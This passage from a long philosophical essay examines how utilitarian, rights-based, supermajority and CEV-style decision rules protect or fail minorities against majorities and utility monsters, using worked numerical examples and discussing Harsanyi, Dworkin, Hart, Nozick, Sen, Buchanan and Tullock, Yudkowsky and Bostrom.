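The philosopher J. J. C. Smart took the opposite view in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1961). He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other beings are in torment, and enjoys the thought. Smart considered this universe better than one with no conscious beings. Goodwill seems to be a reason to agree with him, since the deluded sadist is happy and hurts nobody.

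Harsanyi's argument is more convincing when there is a real victim. Even then, a utilitarian could count the sadist's pleasure and rely on Bentham's axiom that the victim of enmity loses more than the attacker gains. But one victim's loss may not outweigh the combined pleasure of ninety sadists.

Goodwill plays no part in Harsanyi's theorem, whose premises concern risk and unanimous preference, and the exclusion can conflict with unanimity. Suppose the ninety offer to pay the ten to undergo a public humiliation. The humiliation takes 8 units from each of the ten and the payment is worth 9, so each of them gains 1. Paying takes 1 unit from each of the ninety and the spectacle brings them 2, so they also gain 1. All hundred people prefer the deal, and the unanimity premise requires the collective to prefer it too. If we leave out the malicious pleasure, the ninety lose 90 units, the ten gain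 10, and the collective must reject the deal. (Sen's paradox is a related conflict, between unanimity and personal liberty.)

Harsanyi could avoid the conflict by applying his premises to people's preferences after removing the malice. The theorem would still hold, as long as the edited preferences met its axioms. But the unanimity premise would be less attractive, because the collective could reject something that everybody actually wants. Heath (1988) makes a similar complaint in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, where he argues that Harsanyi's theory becomes internally inconsistent when it leaves out choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement. Excluding malice does not seem to make the theory inconsistent, but it does require a moral premise that Harsanyi cannot derive from his theorem.

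The theorem's positive weights do not protect the ten from malice. If the ninety together gain 1.125 units from each unit the ten lose, the net effect is the same as giving the ten's own welfare a weight of -0.125. The ten's full utilities still have positive weights, as the theorem requires, but hurting the ten raises the total.

### Dworkin and Hart on double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He argued that a fair utilitarian calculation should count people's preferences about what they themselves do or get and leave out all external preferences, which are about what others do or get, whether kind or hostile. He considered counting external preferences a form of double counting. *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* illustrates the idea with two people who each want to be rich. Both wishes should count, but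 one person's wish that the other be poor should not.

One of Dworkin's examples is a swimming pool that some people support even though they don't swim. To put numbers on it, suppose 30 people want a pool and 40 want a theatre on the same site. Another 20 would use neither, but vote for the pool because they like the swimmers. The pool wins by 50 to 40 if all preferences count, but loses by 40 to 30 if only personal ones do. Dworkin argues that the swimmers have an unfair advantage because other people's wishes on their behalf are added to their own.

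H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), which Nino (1992) reprints in *Rights*. He pointed out that each of the kindly neighbours has only one vote, so ignoring them would be "undercounting". He gave the example of England's 1967 change to its law on homosexuality, where the support of liberal heterosexuals may well have tipped the balance. Hart could not see how counting that support had treated anybody unequally.

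Hart thought the idea of double counting was irrelevant to hostile preferences. He argued that their content is wrong, because they would deny other people freedom or respect. He also did not accept that a defeated minority always suffers an insult, since the majority's message may only be "You and your supporters are too few." People who lose the freedom to worship or to form relationships object mainly to the damage to their lives, and much less to any lack of equal respect.

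Dworkin (1981) made his case again in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* with the example of Sarah, whom many people love. They want her preferences to count for twice as much as other people's. Suppose a scarce good is worth 5 units to Sarah and 8 to Tom, and each of a hundred admirers gains 0.05 if Sarah gets it. The sum rule gives it to Sarah by 10 to 8, as if her own preference counted double.

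Nobody would accept a constitution that openly gave Sarah double weight. Dworkin argues that a neutral utilitarian constitution has the same effect if it counts her admirers' wish that she get double weight. Utilitarianism is attractive because it treats people as equals, so it undermines itself when it gives weight to the view that some people should count for more.

He expects utilitarians to answer that they count the admirers' disappointment without endorsing their view of Sarah. This answer is fairly strong if utility means welfare, because the disappointment is a real loss. It is weaker if utility means preference, since people could want Sarah to do well without ever learning whether she did.

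Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to count people equally. Everyone with an opinion about Sarah has the same influence, as Hart says, but Sarah's need has more influence than Tom's, as Dworkin says. Giving opinions equal influence does little for the ten in the malicious case, because the ninety hate them and so harming the ten raises the total.

### Laundering preferences

The political theorist Robert Goodin discussed exclusions of this kind in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He distinguished input filters, which remove certain preferences before they are added up to make a collective decision, from output filters, such as constitutional rights, which block certain results. With only an input filter, a law that harms the ten can still pass if enough people want it for acceptable reasons.

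Goodin also suggested that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public, because some motives are embarrassing to admit. Swiss naturalisations rose once councillors had to justify refusals, which fits this idea, although the threat of a court challenge may also explain the rise. Embarrassment can also lead people to hide a motive rather than give it up. For example, someone who dislikes a religious minority can oppose its new place of worship by complaining about traffic.

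Dworkin doubts that people could separate their motives even if they were completely honest. People who object to the public display of pornography may dislike the sight of it, disapprove of the people who buy it, and worry about the attitudes their children will learn. He thinks the words we use for motives are too imprecise to sort such a mixture into acceptable and unacceptable motives.

Dworkin says a society can respond either by ignoring mixed preferences entirely or by refusing to let them justify serious damage to anyone. He prefers the second response, which would allow a town to confine pornography shops to one district, provided that customers had to travel no further than people shopping for diamonds or stereo equipment. The ten's fall from 10 to 2 would presumably count as serious damage.

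### A rule based on consent

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) warns that one version gives great bargaining power to a few fanatics who want to torment heretics. Cederborg proposes that the AI count a preference about a person only if it expresses concern for that person's well-being, or if that person would approve of the AI taking it into account.

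Cederborg argues that without the rule, Steve would have no meaningful influence over which preferences about him the AI adopted, because billions of other people would outweigh him. The rule also handles the humiliation deal better than Harsanyi's exclusion does. The ten could approve of counting the ninety's pleasure in that one decision, since they would all be better off.

| Preference | Leave out malice | Leave out all external preferences | Consent rule |
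|---|---|---|---|
| The ninety enjoy the ten's suffering | Left out | Left out | Left out unless the ten approve |
| Neighbours support a pool for the swimmers' sake | Counts | Left out | Counts |
| D is sincerely horrified by other people's religion | Counts | Left out | Left out unless it expresses concern for the believers or they approve |
| The ninety want the ten's land for themselves | Counts | Counts | Counts |

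D, whose distress could stop a hundred others from practising their religion, had the same figures as the victim of a sacrifice. A rule that excludes preferences based on their content can treat the two differently, because D wants to control how other people live, while the victim wants to avoid suffering.

Punishment is a harder test for the consent rule. Suppose Steve has robbed a shop, and the owner wants him in prison because he deserves it. This wish expresses no concern for Steve, and he does not approve of it, so it does not count. Other people's wish to be safe still counts and may be enough to justify prison. The rule can allow punishment that protects people, but it gives no weight to the belief that the guilty should suffer even if nobody becomes safer. Harsanyi's list raises a similar problem because it includes resentment, and a persecuted minority has good reason to resent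 its persecutors.

We could make an exception for deserved punishment, but we would then have to decide which norms deserve enforcement. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from altruistic punishment, which means punishing someone for breaking a social norm. The fanatics also believe that heretics have broken a norm, so this distinction alone doesn't let us count the shopkeeper's wish and ignore theirs.

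Parents' wishes for their children are external preferences, though often kind ones. Harsanyi argues in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992) that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness and only secondarily for their own. Under the consent rule, a mother's wish to have her son vaccinated counts even if he objects. Her wish that he take over the family business may be more about the family than about him. A small child cannot give informed approval, and the approval he would give as an adult may depend on how his mother raises him.

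Religious belief makes it hard to say what counts as concern for someone's well-being. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save Steve from hell. D may be horrified because the hundred believers seem to be ruining their souls. If sincere concern is enough, both the inquisitor's wish and D's count. If the concern must be for what is really good for Steve, someone has to decide whether the inquisitor's religion is true. If Steve decides what is good for him, the inquisitor's wish no longer counts, but neither does a friend's wish that he stop drinking, unless Steve would approve of it.

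Cederborg claims that the rule protects the heretics on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms. This is plausible for fanatics who want heretics to suffer as much as possible, but less plausible for the inquisitor. Hart makes a similar point when he says that a majority may override views it considers sinful out of concern for the people who hold them.

The rule also needs a test for when a preference is "about" Steve. Dworkin faced this problem with white applicants who want a law school to exclude Black applicants. As Hart explains, Dworkin treated the wish as personal if an applicant only wanted to improve his own chances of admission. Dworkin treated a wish for all-white company as external if it depended on prejudice, although the excluded applicants lose the same opportunity in both cases.

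Under the consent rule, the first applicant could describe his wish as just a wish for a place at the school. If every preference whose satisfaction would harm Steve counted as about him, he could veto almost anything, but if only preferences for him to be harmed counted, people could hurt him as much as they liked in pursuit of something else.

### Greed, kindness and outside standards

None of these exclusions helps the ten in the original worked case. The ninety each want one unit for themselves and would be just as happy if the ten lost nothing. All 90 units of their gain still count, so H still wins. M also wants only its own gain, so it still wins. Hart makes the same objection to Dworkin, pointing out that people may want to suppress free speech simply because they think it threatens their prosperity or security.

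The exclusions also require a moral standard that does not come from the preferences themselves, since a sadist's wish can be as strong, stable and well informed as anybody else's. Harsanyi mentions the German philosopher Leonard Nelson, who argued that we have to respect only people's legitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for legitimacy. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward, but left it for another occasion. Without such a theory, whoever decides which preferences are antisocial has considerable power. For example, a government could dismiss a poor minority's demand for equal treatment as envy.

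Dworkin's broader exclusion needs less moral judgement, because it treats kind and hostile preferences alike. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng supports excluding concern for others, whether kind or malicious, insofar as it does not affect a person's own happiness. But this would still count the pleasure of the malicious ninety, because the ten's suffering makes them happier.

Leaving out kind preferences can remove a minority's last protection. Suppose 41 of the original ninety would give up their own gain to spare the ten. Q then wins by 51 to 49. If we leave out all external preferences, those 41 people count as supporters of H again, and H wins by 90 to 10. The legal scholar John Hart Ely observed in 1983 that Dworkin's scheme would also forbid people to form their political preferences on utilitarian grounds, because such preferences depend on what other people want.

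Counting kind preferences has its own risk, because people are often kindest to members of their own group. Suppose a policy gives each of the ninety half a unit and takes 8 units from each of the ten. It fails, because the ninety gain only 45 in total and the ten lose 80. But if each of the ninety gains another half unit from seeing the rest of the majority do well, their total gain rises to 90 and the policy passes, although nobody wishes the ten any harm and every one of these preferences satisfies the consent rule.

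## Rights, vetoes and supermajorities

Rights and vetoes forbid certain actions, or let some people block them, however large the total gain would be. They work whatever people's motives are, whereas leaving out hostile preferences does not stop a greedy majority. Utility again means welfare, except in Sen's paradox, which uses only rankings.

### Side constraints

Nozick thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. A government may try to maximise total welfare, for example, but only through actions that violate nobody's rights. He contrasted this view with that of a "utilitarian of rights", who wants to minimise the total of rights violations, weighted by seriousness. Such a person would punish someone innocent to calm a mob if the mob would otherwise commit worse crimes.

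The difference between a utilitarianism of rights and side constraints matters to a minority. Suppose the ninety threaten a riot that will kill twenty bystanders unless the authorities hand over the ten to be killed. A utilitarian of rights hands them over, because ten killings are fewer than twenty. On that view, a majority could get its way by threatening enough violations. If the right to life is a side constraint, the authorities must refuse and try to stop the rioters by other means, even if they expect to fail.

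Nozick saw that if rights violations are so bad, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one that would prevent several. Like Rawls, he appealed to the separateness of persons, arguing that there is no social entity that accepts a loss for its own later good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds two gaps in this reply. First, utilitarians don't have to believe in a social entity, because they can hold that it is rational to reduce total losses, whoever bears them, and that one person's prudence is a special case of this. Second, Nozick moves from the claim that nobody has a reason to bear a loss for others to the claim that it is wrong to impose one. The claim about wrongness needs its own defence, and he bases it on respect for people as separate agents.

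### What the constraints block and what they leave open

In the monster case, side constraints forbid M from taking what the hundred others own without their consent, however much M would gain. They also distinguish between the victim and D, whose figures were identical. Forcing the victim down to -90 to benefit a hundred others violates the victim's rights. But the hundred believers whose religion horrifies D are not attacking D or taking anything from D, so D has no right to stop them.

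A ban on taking does not determine who should get things that nobody owns. If M and the others find a store of unowned crates, a government that maximises welfare within the constraints will still give every crate to M. Nozick's theory does not give governments that goal, and it lets whoever first acquires an unowned thing keep it, provided that this does not leave others worse off in certain ways.

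The constraints also leave open how much people must do for someone in agony. Nozick's rights are almost entirely negative, and he held that failing to give people what they greatly need does not violate their rights. A hundred comfortable people may therefore leave Chappell's negative utility monster to suffer, even if they could relieve its agony with almost no sacrifice. They may choose to help, but the government may not tax them to pay for it, because Nozick considered taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour. He expected many readers to find his view callous and wrote that he had once done so too.

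Nozick's rights protect people only from certain kinds of treatment, so how well these constraints protect the ten depends on how H harms them. If the ninety seize their land, H violates their rights. If the ninety stop buying from their shops, or vote to close a public hospital that mainly treats them, the ten could still fall to 2 without any violation of their rights.

### Rights with a threshold

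Nozick hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate a constraint to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". One answer is that rights have a threshold, meaning that they hold until enough is at stake. Nozick described a similar limit on a borrowed tool, which the borrower may use in a certain way only if the gain exceeds a specified amount, and he thought the object was still a tool. By the same reasoning, other people may still use a person whose rights have a threshold if the gain is large enough.

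Suppose harming people is permissible only if others gain more than 100 times what the victims lose. In the worked case, the ten lose 80 units in total, so the others would have to gain more than 8,000, and the ninety gain only 90. But the harm would become permissible if 8,001 people each gained one unit. In the monster case, the hundred others lose 90 units in total, so M would have to gain more than 9,000. The threshold has the same effect as counting every loss 100 times, and a large enough majority, or a monster that gains enough, can still cross it.

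Raising the threshold also rules out small sacrifices that would prevent much larger losses. In a world of eight billion people, the threshold must be about 100 million to protect the ten from being sacrificed for one-unit gains to everyone else. At that threshold, it would be wrong to take eight units from each of ten people even to save 80 million others from losing 100 units each.

A better threshold might count only the prevention of disaster and ignore gains to people who are already comfortable. No number of one-unit gains would then justify H. M could never cross the threshold, but the negative utility monster could, because relieving it would prevent enormous suffering. That seems right to anyone who thinks we owe the monster help, but it also means that enough agony could justify sacrificing innocent people.

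### Two readers and one book

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that giving each person even a small private sphere can conflict with following unanimous preferences. Following unanimous preferences can therefore be illiberal, a complaint critics had often made about majority voting.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, usually called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more to see Prude have to read it.

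| Rank | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Now suppose that what people read is their own business:

- Prude is entitled to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude".
- Lewd is entitled to decide between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody".
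- Both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by unanimity "Prude" ranks above "Lewd".

Each option ranks below another, so the rule can't choose any option without overriding either one person's right or a preference that both people share.

In its general form, the theorem is that no rule can at once handle every possible set of individual rankings, follow unanimous preferences, and let at least two people each decide between one pair of options. In the book example, the two pairs overlap. For a case where they don't, let Ann decide between a and b, and let Ben decide between c and d. Ann ranks the options d, a, b, c, and Ben ranks them b, c, d, a. Then a beats b by Ann's right, and c beats d by Ben's. Everyone prefers b to c and d to a, which again makes a cycle. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal (2009)*, a set of slides on the theorem, shows that even weaker rights are enough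 for the result, such as Ann's preference for a over b being decisive even if the opposite preference would not be.

### The ways out, and what they mean for a minority

A second case with the same structure shows what a minority could lose. The ten practise a minority religion, and the ninety have the right to stop trading with them. The ten most want to worship and trade, but would give up their religion to avoid a boycott. The ninety most want the religion to end. If it continues, they would rather boycott the ten than trade with them.

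Worship with trade ranks above no worship because the ten have a right to worship. Worship with a boycott ranks above worship with trade because the ninety have a right not to trade. But everyone prefers no worship to worship with a boycott.

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people sometimes waive their rights. Under his proposal, a right lapses if insisting on it would lead, through other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome its holder likes no better than the result of giving way. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd is entitled to read it, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude's right therefore lapses, and he reads the book. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes Gibbard's version of rights as consistent with Sen's other conditions.

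The same reasoning takes away the ten's right to worship, because insisting on it would lead to the boycott. The ten would rather lose the right than be boycotted. But a majority could then make a minority's rights lapse by ensuring that exercising them has bad consequences. *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, which also weakens rights to make them compatible with unanimity, concedes that its solutions have deficiencies too.

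Nozick's solution gives up unanimity. On his view, exercising a right removes options rather than ranking them. If someone with a right to live in New York or Massachusetts chooses Massachusetts, every option in which they live in New York is removed, and society chooses among the rest. Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. They are free to make a contract under which Prude reads it, but someone would have to check that he was actually reading it. The ten keep their right to worship, though they may still give it up to end the boycott.

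Sen's solution, published in 1976, relies on people who respect each other's rights. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara explain in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (2003) that a "liberal individual" asks for a preference to count only if it is compatible with other people's choices within their own protected spheres. If Prude is liberal, he still wishes to read the book in Lewd's place, but doesn't want that wish to count. The preferences that count are then no longer unanimous, and Lewd reads the book. One liberal person is enough, because unanimity requires everybody.

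| Solution | What gives way | The book | The minority religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard | A right that would backfire on its holder | Prude reads it | The ten give it up |
| Nozick | Unanimous preference | Lewd reads it, unless they agree otherwise | The ten practise it under a boycott, unless they agree otherwise |
| Sen | Unanimous preference, if someone is liberal | Lewd reads it | The ten practise it under a boycott |

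None of these solutions gives the ten what they most want, because the ninety have a right not to trade with them. To give it to them, a society would have to limit that right, for instance with a law against religious discrimination.

So a great deal depends on who has which rights. Gibbard showed that private spheres can even conflict with each other. Suppose Ann wants her shirt to match Ben's, while Ben wants his to differ from hers. If each can veto any combination of shirts that they would like better after changing their own, between them they veto every combination. Economists who developed Nozick's idea avoid this by giving each person a right to choose their own shirt, rather than a right to a certain combination. But according to Gotoh and colleagues, versions of Sen's conflict between rights and unanimity still arise.

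Rights are harder to assign when an activity affects other people. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in the same public space, where one could claim a right to smoke and the other a right to clean air. They propose that people rank both outcomes and the procedures that lead to them, and identify conditions under which a society can choose its system of rights in this way while leaving purely personal matters to each individual. Their examples of personal matters are sleeping postures and shirt colours, which are usually less controversial than a minority's religion or sexuality. The economist Michael Farrell, whom they quote, expected the boundary of private life to remain a major political issue. A majority that sets this boundary can leave members of a minority very little to decide for themselves.

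### Supermajorities

A constitution can require a supermajority for every change instead of listing rights. A minority that makes up a share m of the voters can block a measure on its own only if the required share of votes is greater than 1 − m. For example, a minority of 10% of voters needs a threshold above 90% to block a measure.

| Votes needed out of 100 | Smallest group that can block a measure |
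|---|---|
| 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 |
| 75 | 26 |
| 90 | 11 |
| 91 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 |

In the worked case, H passes if it needs 90 votes and fails if it needs 91. The two-thirds and three-quarters majorities that many constitutions require would not help the ten. A voting rule has to require unanimity to protect a single victim.

A high threshold protects whatever is already in place, even if that is H. Suppose H is in force, and 80 of the ninety come to regret it. Together with the ten victims, they cast 90 votes to return to Q, one short of the 91 required. The ten remaining supporters of H can therefore keep the victims at 2 indefinitely. In 1964, ending a debate in the US Senate similarly required two-thirds of the senators voting. Southern senators used the rule to delay the Civil Rights Act for weeks, until a vote of 71 to 29 ended their filibuster.

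### Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how high a threshold a rational person would choose. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) distinguishes two costs. External costs are those that other people's decisions impose on an individual. They are highest if any one person can act for the group, as in a town where each resident can order repairs to their own street at public expense. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, because nobody would consent to an uncompensated loss. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best threshold minimises the sum of the two.

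Suppose a group of 100 requires K votes, external costs are 100 − K, and decision costs are 100/(101 − K).

| Votes needed (K) | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 2 | 51 |
| 67 | 33 | 2.9 | 35.9 |
| 91 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The best threshold in this example is 91. If the issue is less important and external costs are only a quarter as high, the best threshold falls to 81, so the ten can no longer block anything on their own.

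Bargaining makes decision costs rise steeply near unanimity. When a measure needs only some of the votes, its supporters can replace anyone who asks for too much. When it needs every vote, each voter can block it, and Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn to be rewarded. They argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that decision costs are the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity.

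Their calculation assumes that people can't tell in advance who will be on the winning side, but a member of a solid majority can. Each of the ninety can expect to impose costs on the ten and bear none in return, so none has reason to want a threshold above 90. Averaging external costs over all hundred people also hides that the same ten people bear them.

Buchanan and Tullock recommend different thresholds for different decisions, with near-unanimity for measures that restrict established human or property rights. This would protect the ten's land, but it would also have protected slave owners, because the law treated the people they enslaved as property. A constitution could set a low threshold for ending an injustice and a high one for creating it, but someone must then decide which measures end an injustice and which create one.

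### Vetoes and the person who objects to everything

Unanimity has one great advantage over the sum rule, which is that the winners must compensate the losers. In the worked case, if people can transfer welfare to one another without loss, each of the ninety can give up 0.9 of the unit they gain under H, which gives each of the ten 8.1 and leaves everyone at 10.1. M can likewise give each of the hundred others 0.95 in return for their consent and keep 5 of the 100 units it gains.

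The same power lets any of the ten refuse to sign until they receive nearly all of the ten units that H adds to the total. The problem is worse with someone like D. Under the sum rule, D could block the hundred believers' practice only if D's distress outweighed the 90 units they gain from it. With a general veto, D can block it with mild distaste or none, and could demand most of those 90 units in return for consent. A person with ordinary feelings can therefore get as much as a utility monster by withholding consent.

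A right to one's own body, home or beliefs does not have this effect, because it gives D no say over what the hundred do among themselves, whereas a general veto also gives each person power over everyone else's life.

We could try to remove the advantage of stubbornness by judging options by people's welfare instead of their votes, and permitting any option that makes nobody worse off. D could then no longer block an option by bluffing, but real distress would still count. Whether an option passes this test also depends on what we compare it with.

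Doing nothing always passes the test if we compare each option with what would happen if nobody acted. Almost any other option will fail in a large population. Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of making any given person worse off, independently of everyone else. The chance that it harms nobody is 99.99% for a hundred people and about 37% for a million. For eight billion people it is less than one in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The test would forbid nearly every reform, including one that frees the ten from H while making the ninety slightly worse off.

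If we instead compare each option with how people were doing before, even inaction can be impermissible. Suppose a hundred farmers each had a welfare of 10 last year, but a drought limits this year's total to 950. However they share the water, somebody will be worse off than last year. Or suppose the hundred believers have long practised their religion, and D has only just found out. Letting them continue makes D worse off than before, and stopping them makes the believers worse off, so neither option is permissible. The more people there are, the more likely it is that somebody like D exists for any given practice.

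Ignoring losses of up to one unit helps with the drought, because the farmers can then share the water equally and live at 9.5 each. It doesn't help the believers, because D loses 100 units. It also lets M take 0.9 units from each of a hundred people without compensating them.

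## Coherent extrapolated volition and bargaining between delegates

A general veto lets one person stop anything, however weak the objection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a milder rule, in which objections count for more than support but must be strong or widely shared to succeed. The rule was part of a plan in which a superintelligent AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together".

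Utility here means strength of preference, and the welfare figures from earlier cases again stand in for it.

### From wishes to volitions

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out someone's volition from what they are like now.

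Extrapolation can also remove hostile wishes. In another example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. This goes further than correcting Fred's factual mistakes, but it still relies on Fred's own standards. Extrapolation would not remove the hatred of someone who had thought carefully about it and approved of it, like Harsanyi's calm and well-informed sadist.

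Yudkowsky describes three ways in which a volition can be unclear:

- Spread: the AI can't predict what the person would want, because several answers are likely.
- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain both with a banana and without one.
- Distance: the volition would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

If humanity's volition has too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open, ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

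### Easier to stop than to start

For Yudkowsky, a volition is coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few people strongly oppose them. Coherence rises with the number of people who agree and with the strength of their feelings or the firmness of their philosophy. It falls as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. Coherence is therefore not simply a majority vote, since a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might be countered by a strong, clear preference of 10%.

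Yudkowsky gives no formula, but made-up numbers show how a minority could outweigh a majority. If sixty people each have a preference of strength 1, halved because it is muddled, their total is 30. Ten people with clear opposing preferences of strength 5 have a total of 50. Like the sum rule, this comparison requires a common scale for different people's preferences, which Yudkowsky does not supply.

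Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, especially if preventing it would rule out only a narrow range of possible futures. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

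To see how this affects a minority, suppose the AI brings something about only if total support is at least twice as strong as opposition, and prevents something if support for preventing it is at least half as strong as opposition to preventing it. In the last row of the table, D's distress at other people's religion is 50 instead of the earlier 100.

| Request to the AI | Strength for | Strength against | Sum rule | With the two thresholds |
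|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out H | 90 | 80 | Yes | No |
| Give M its gain | 100 | 90 | Yes | No |
| Stop the ninety from carrying out H themselves | 80 | 90 | No | Yes |
| Stop a hundred believers from practising the religion that distresses D | 50 | 90 | No | Yes |

The thresholds protect the ten whether the AI or the majority would do the harm, and they also stop M. But they help D too, who needed a distress of more than 90 to win under the sum rule and now needs only 45. The ten and D both want the AI to stop what other people are doing, so a rule that makes this easier helps both. Banning one religious practice also rules out only a narrow range of futures, which further reduces the distress D needs. D would lose only if extrapolation weakened D's horror, for instance because the horror rested on a mistake about the religion.

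### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rules

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days, and kept both the rules and the change in the final essay. He had come to see his plan as an "initial dynamic", a procedure the AI runs first to find out what humanity would prefer to replace it with. If replacing it required broad agreement, the programmers' first attempt might be almost impossible to correct, and a rule requiring compromise would be particularly hard to remove because removing it would also take compromise.

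He therefore reclassified the rules as features of a society people might later choose to live in. The initial dynamic could still include them, but only if they did not interfere with better rules. A strong enough win might lead to a rewrite of the whole procedure.

A high threshold for change can keep an injustice in place, as it did when ten supporters of H held the victims at 2, so Yudkowsky had a good reason to avoid one. But without such a threshold, the extrapolated majority can discard the protection of a minority.

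### The tyranny of the extrapolated majority

One alternative is to extrapolate each person's volition separately and give everyone their own wish. Yudkowsky considers the objection that a collective volition risks a "tyranny of the extrapolated majority", and replies that a collective procedure can decide to become an individual one, but not the other way round. Starting with individual volitions would permanently fix the programmers' view of who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. His example is a six-month-old baby, whose extrapolated volition might not include growing into a human adult. He suspects that 95% of people would want to overrule the baby's volition, and asks whether that tyranny would be so bad.

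This is a good reason to keep the first step reversible, but it does not make a minority safe, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He imagined that 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility".

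He nevertheless refused to start with a bill of rights. An AI can learn that a right is inalienable only from people who think so, and if most people would not think so even after extrapolation, including the right would let the programmers overrule humanity. He guessed that the next procedure would contain a bill of rights, but thought at least three rights would be wrong if he wrote down ten himself.

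He proposed an off switch instead. A "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could also refuse to go ahead, but could not adjust the result to their liking. If the first definition of humanity's volition failed, he would limit them to about three tries, to stop them from searching for a definition that suited them.

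An off switch is most useful against outcomes worse than having no AI at all. A judge who saw a future that cured every disease but left ten people in a hundred at 2 would have to accept the harm or give up the cures.

A later account of the plan, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a more elaborate check for the case where 90% of people would happily own artificial beings as slaves. The AI extrapolates everyone, then asks the extrapolated contributors to the project to approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, leaving out the parts of people that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down safely, and its designers either rethink what to do or follow a fallback plan agreed in advance. Arbital defends the exclusion as poetic justice,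 since anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally can hardly complain when others do so. Whether the check would protect the artificial beings, or any minority, depends on whether the contributors care about them.

### A parliament that expects a lottery

Arbital also explains how a minority might protect itself through bargaining. The idea comes from the problem of a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote. A small group of delegates can win on the issues most important to their theory by giving way on others, much like a voter with storable votes.

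If one theory had more than half the delegates, they would not need to bargain, so Bostrom had all delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as if someone drew one ballot at random. In fact the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord developed the model in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) and called the imagined lottery "proportional chances voting". Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the delegates are imaginary and can be assumed not to.

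Newberry and Ord illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Forty of her hundred delegates care only about human welfare and want her to have the pork pie she would enjoy most. Thirty care about animals with backbones and prefer linguine with clams. Ten care about all animals and want lentil curry, while the last twenty only insist that she avoid pork. Few delegates like the curry best, but none strongly object to it, so it is the likely compromise.

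To apply this to humanity, we give each person a delegate who represents their extrapolated volition. In the worked case, ninety delegates favour H and ten favour Q. If they make no deal, they expect a lottery with a 90% chance of H and a 10% chance of Q, which gives each of the ninety an average of 10.9 and each of the ten an average of 2.8. Suppose a third option gives the ninety 10.95 each and the ten 6 each. Under ordinary majority voting, the ninety would reject it because H gives them 11. In the parliament, all hundred delegates prefer it to the lottery, so they vote for it.

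The lottery gives the ten influence only in proportion to their numbers. Each of the ninety will give up at most 0.1, a tenth of the gain from H. If the only way to help the ten is to transfer welfare to them, those concessions add up to 9 units and raise each of the ten from 2 to 2.9. The ten do well only when the majority can get nearly everything it wants without hurting them. If Q and H are the only options, there is nothing to trade, and H wins by 90 votes to 10.

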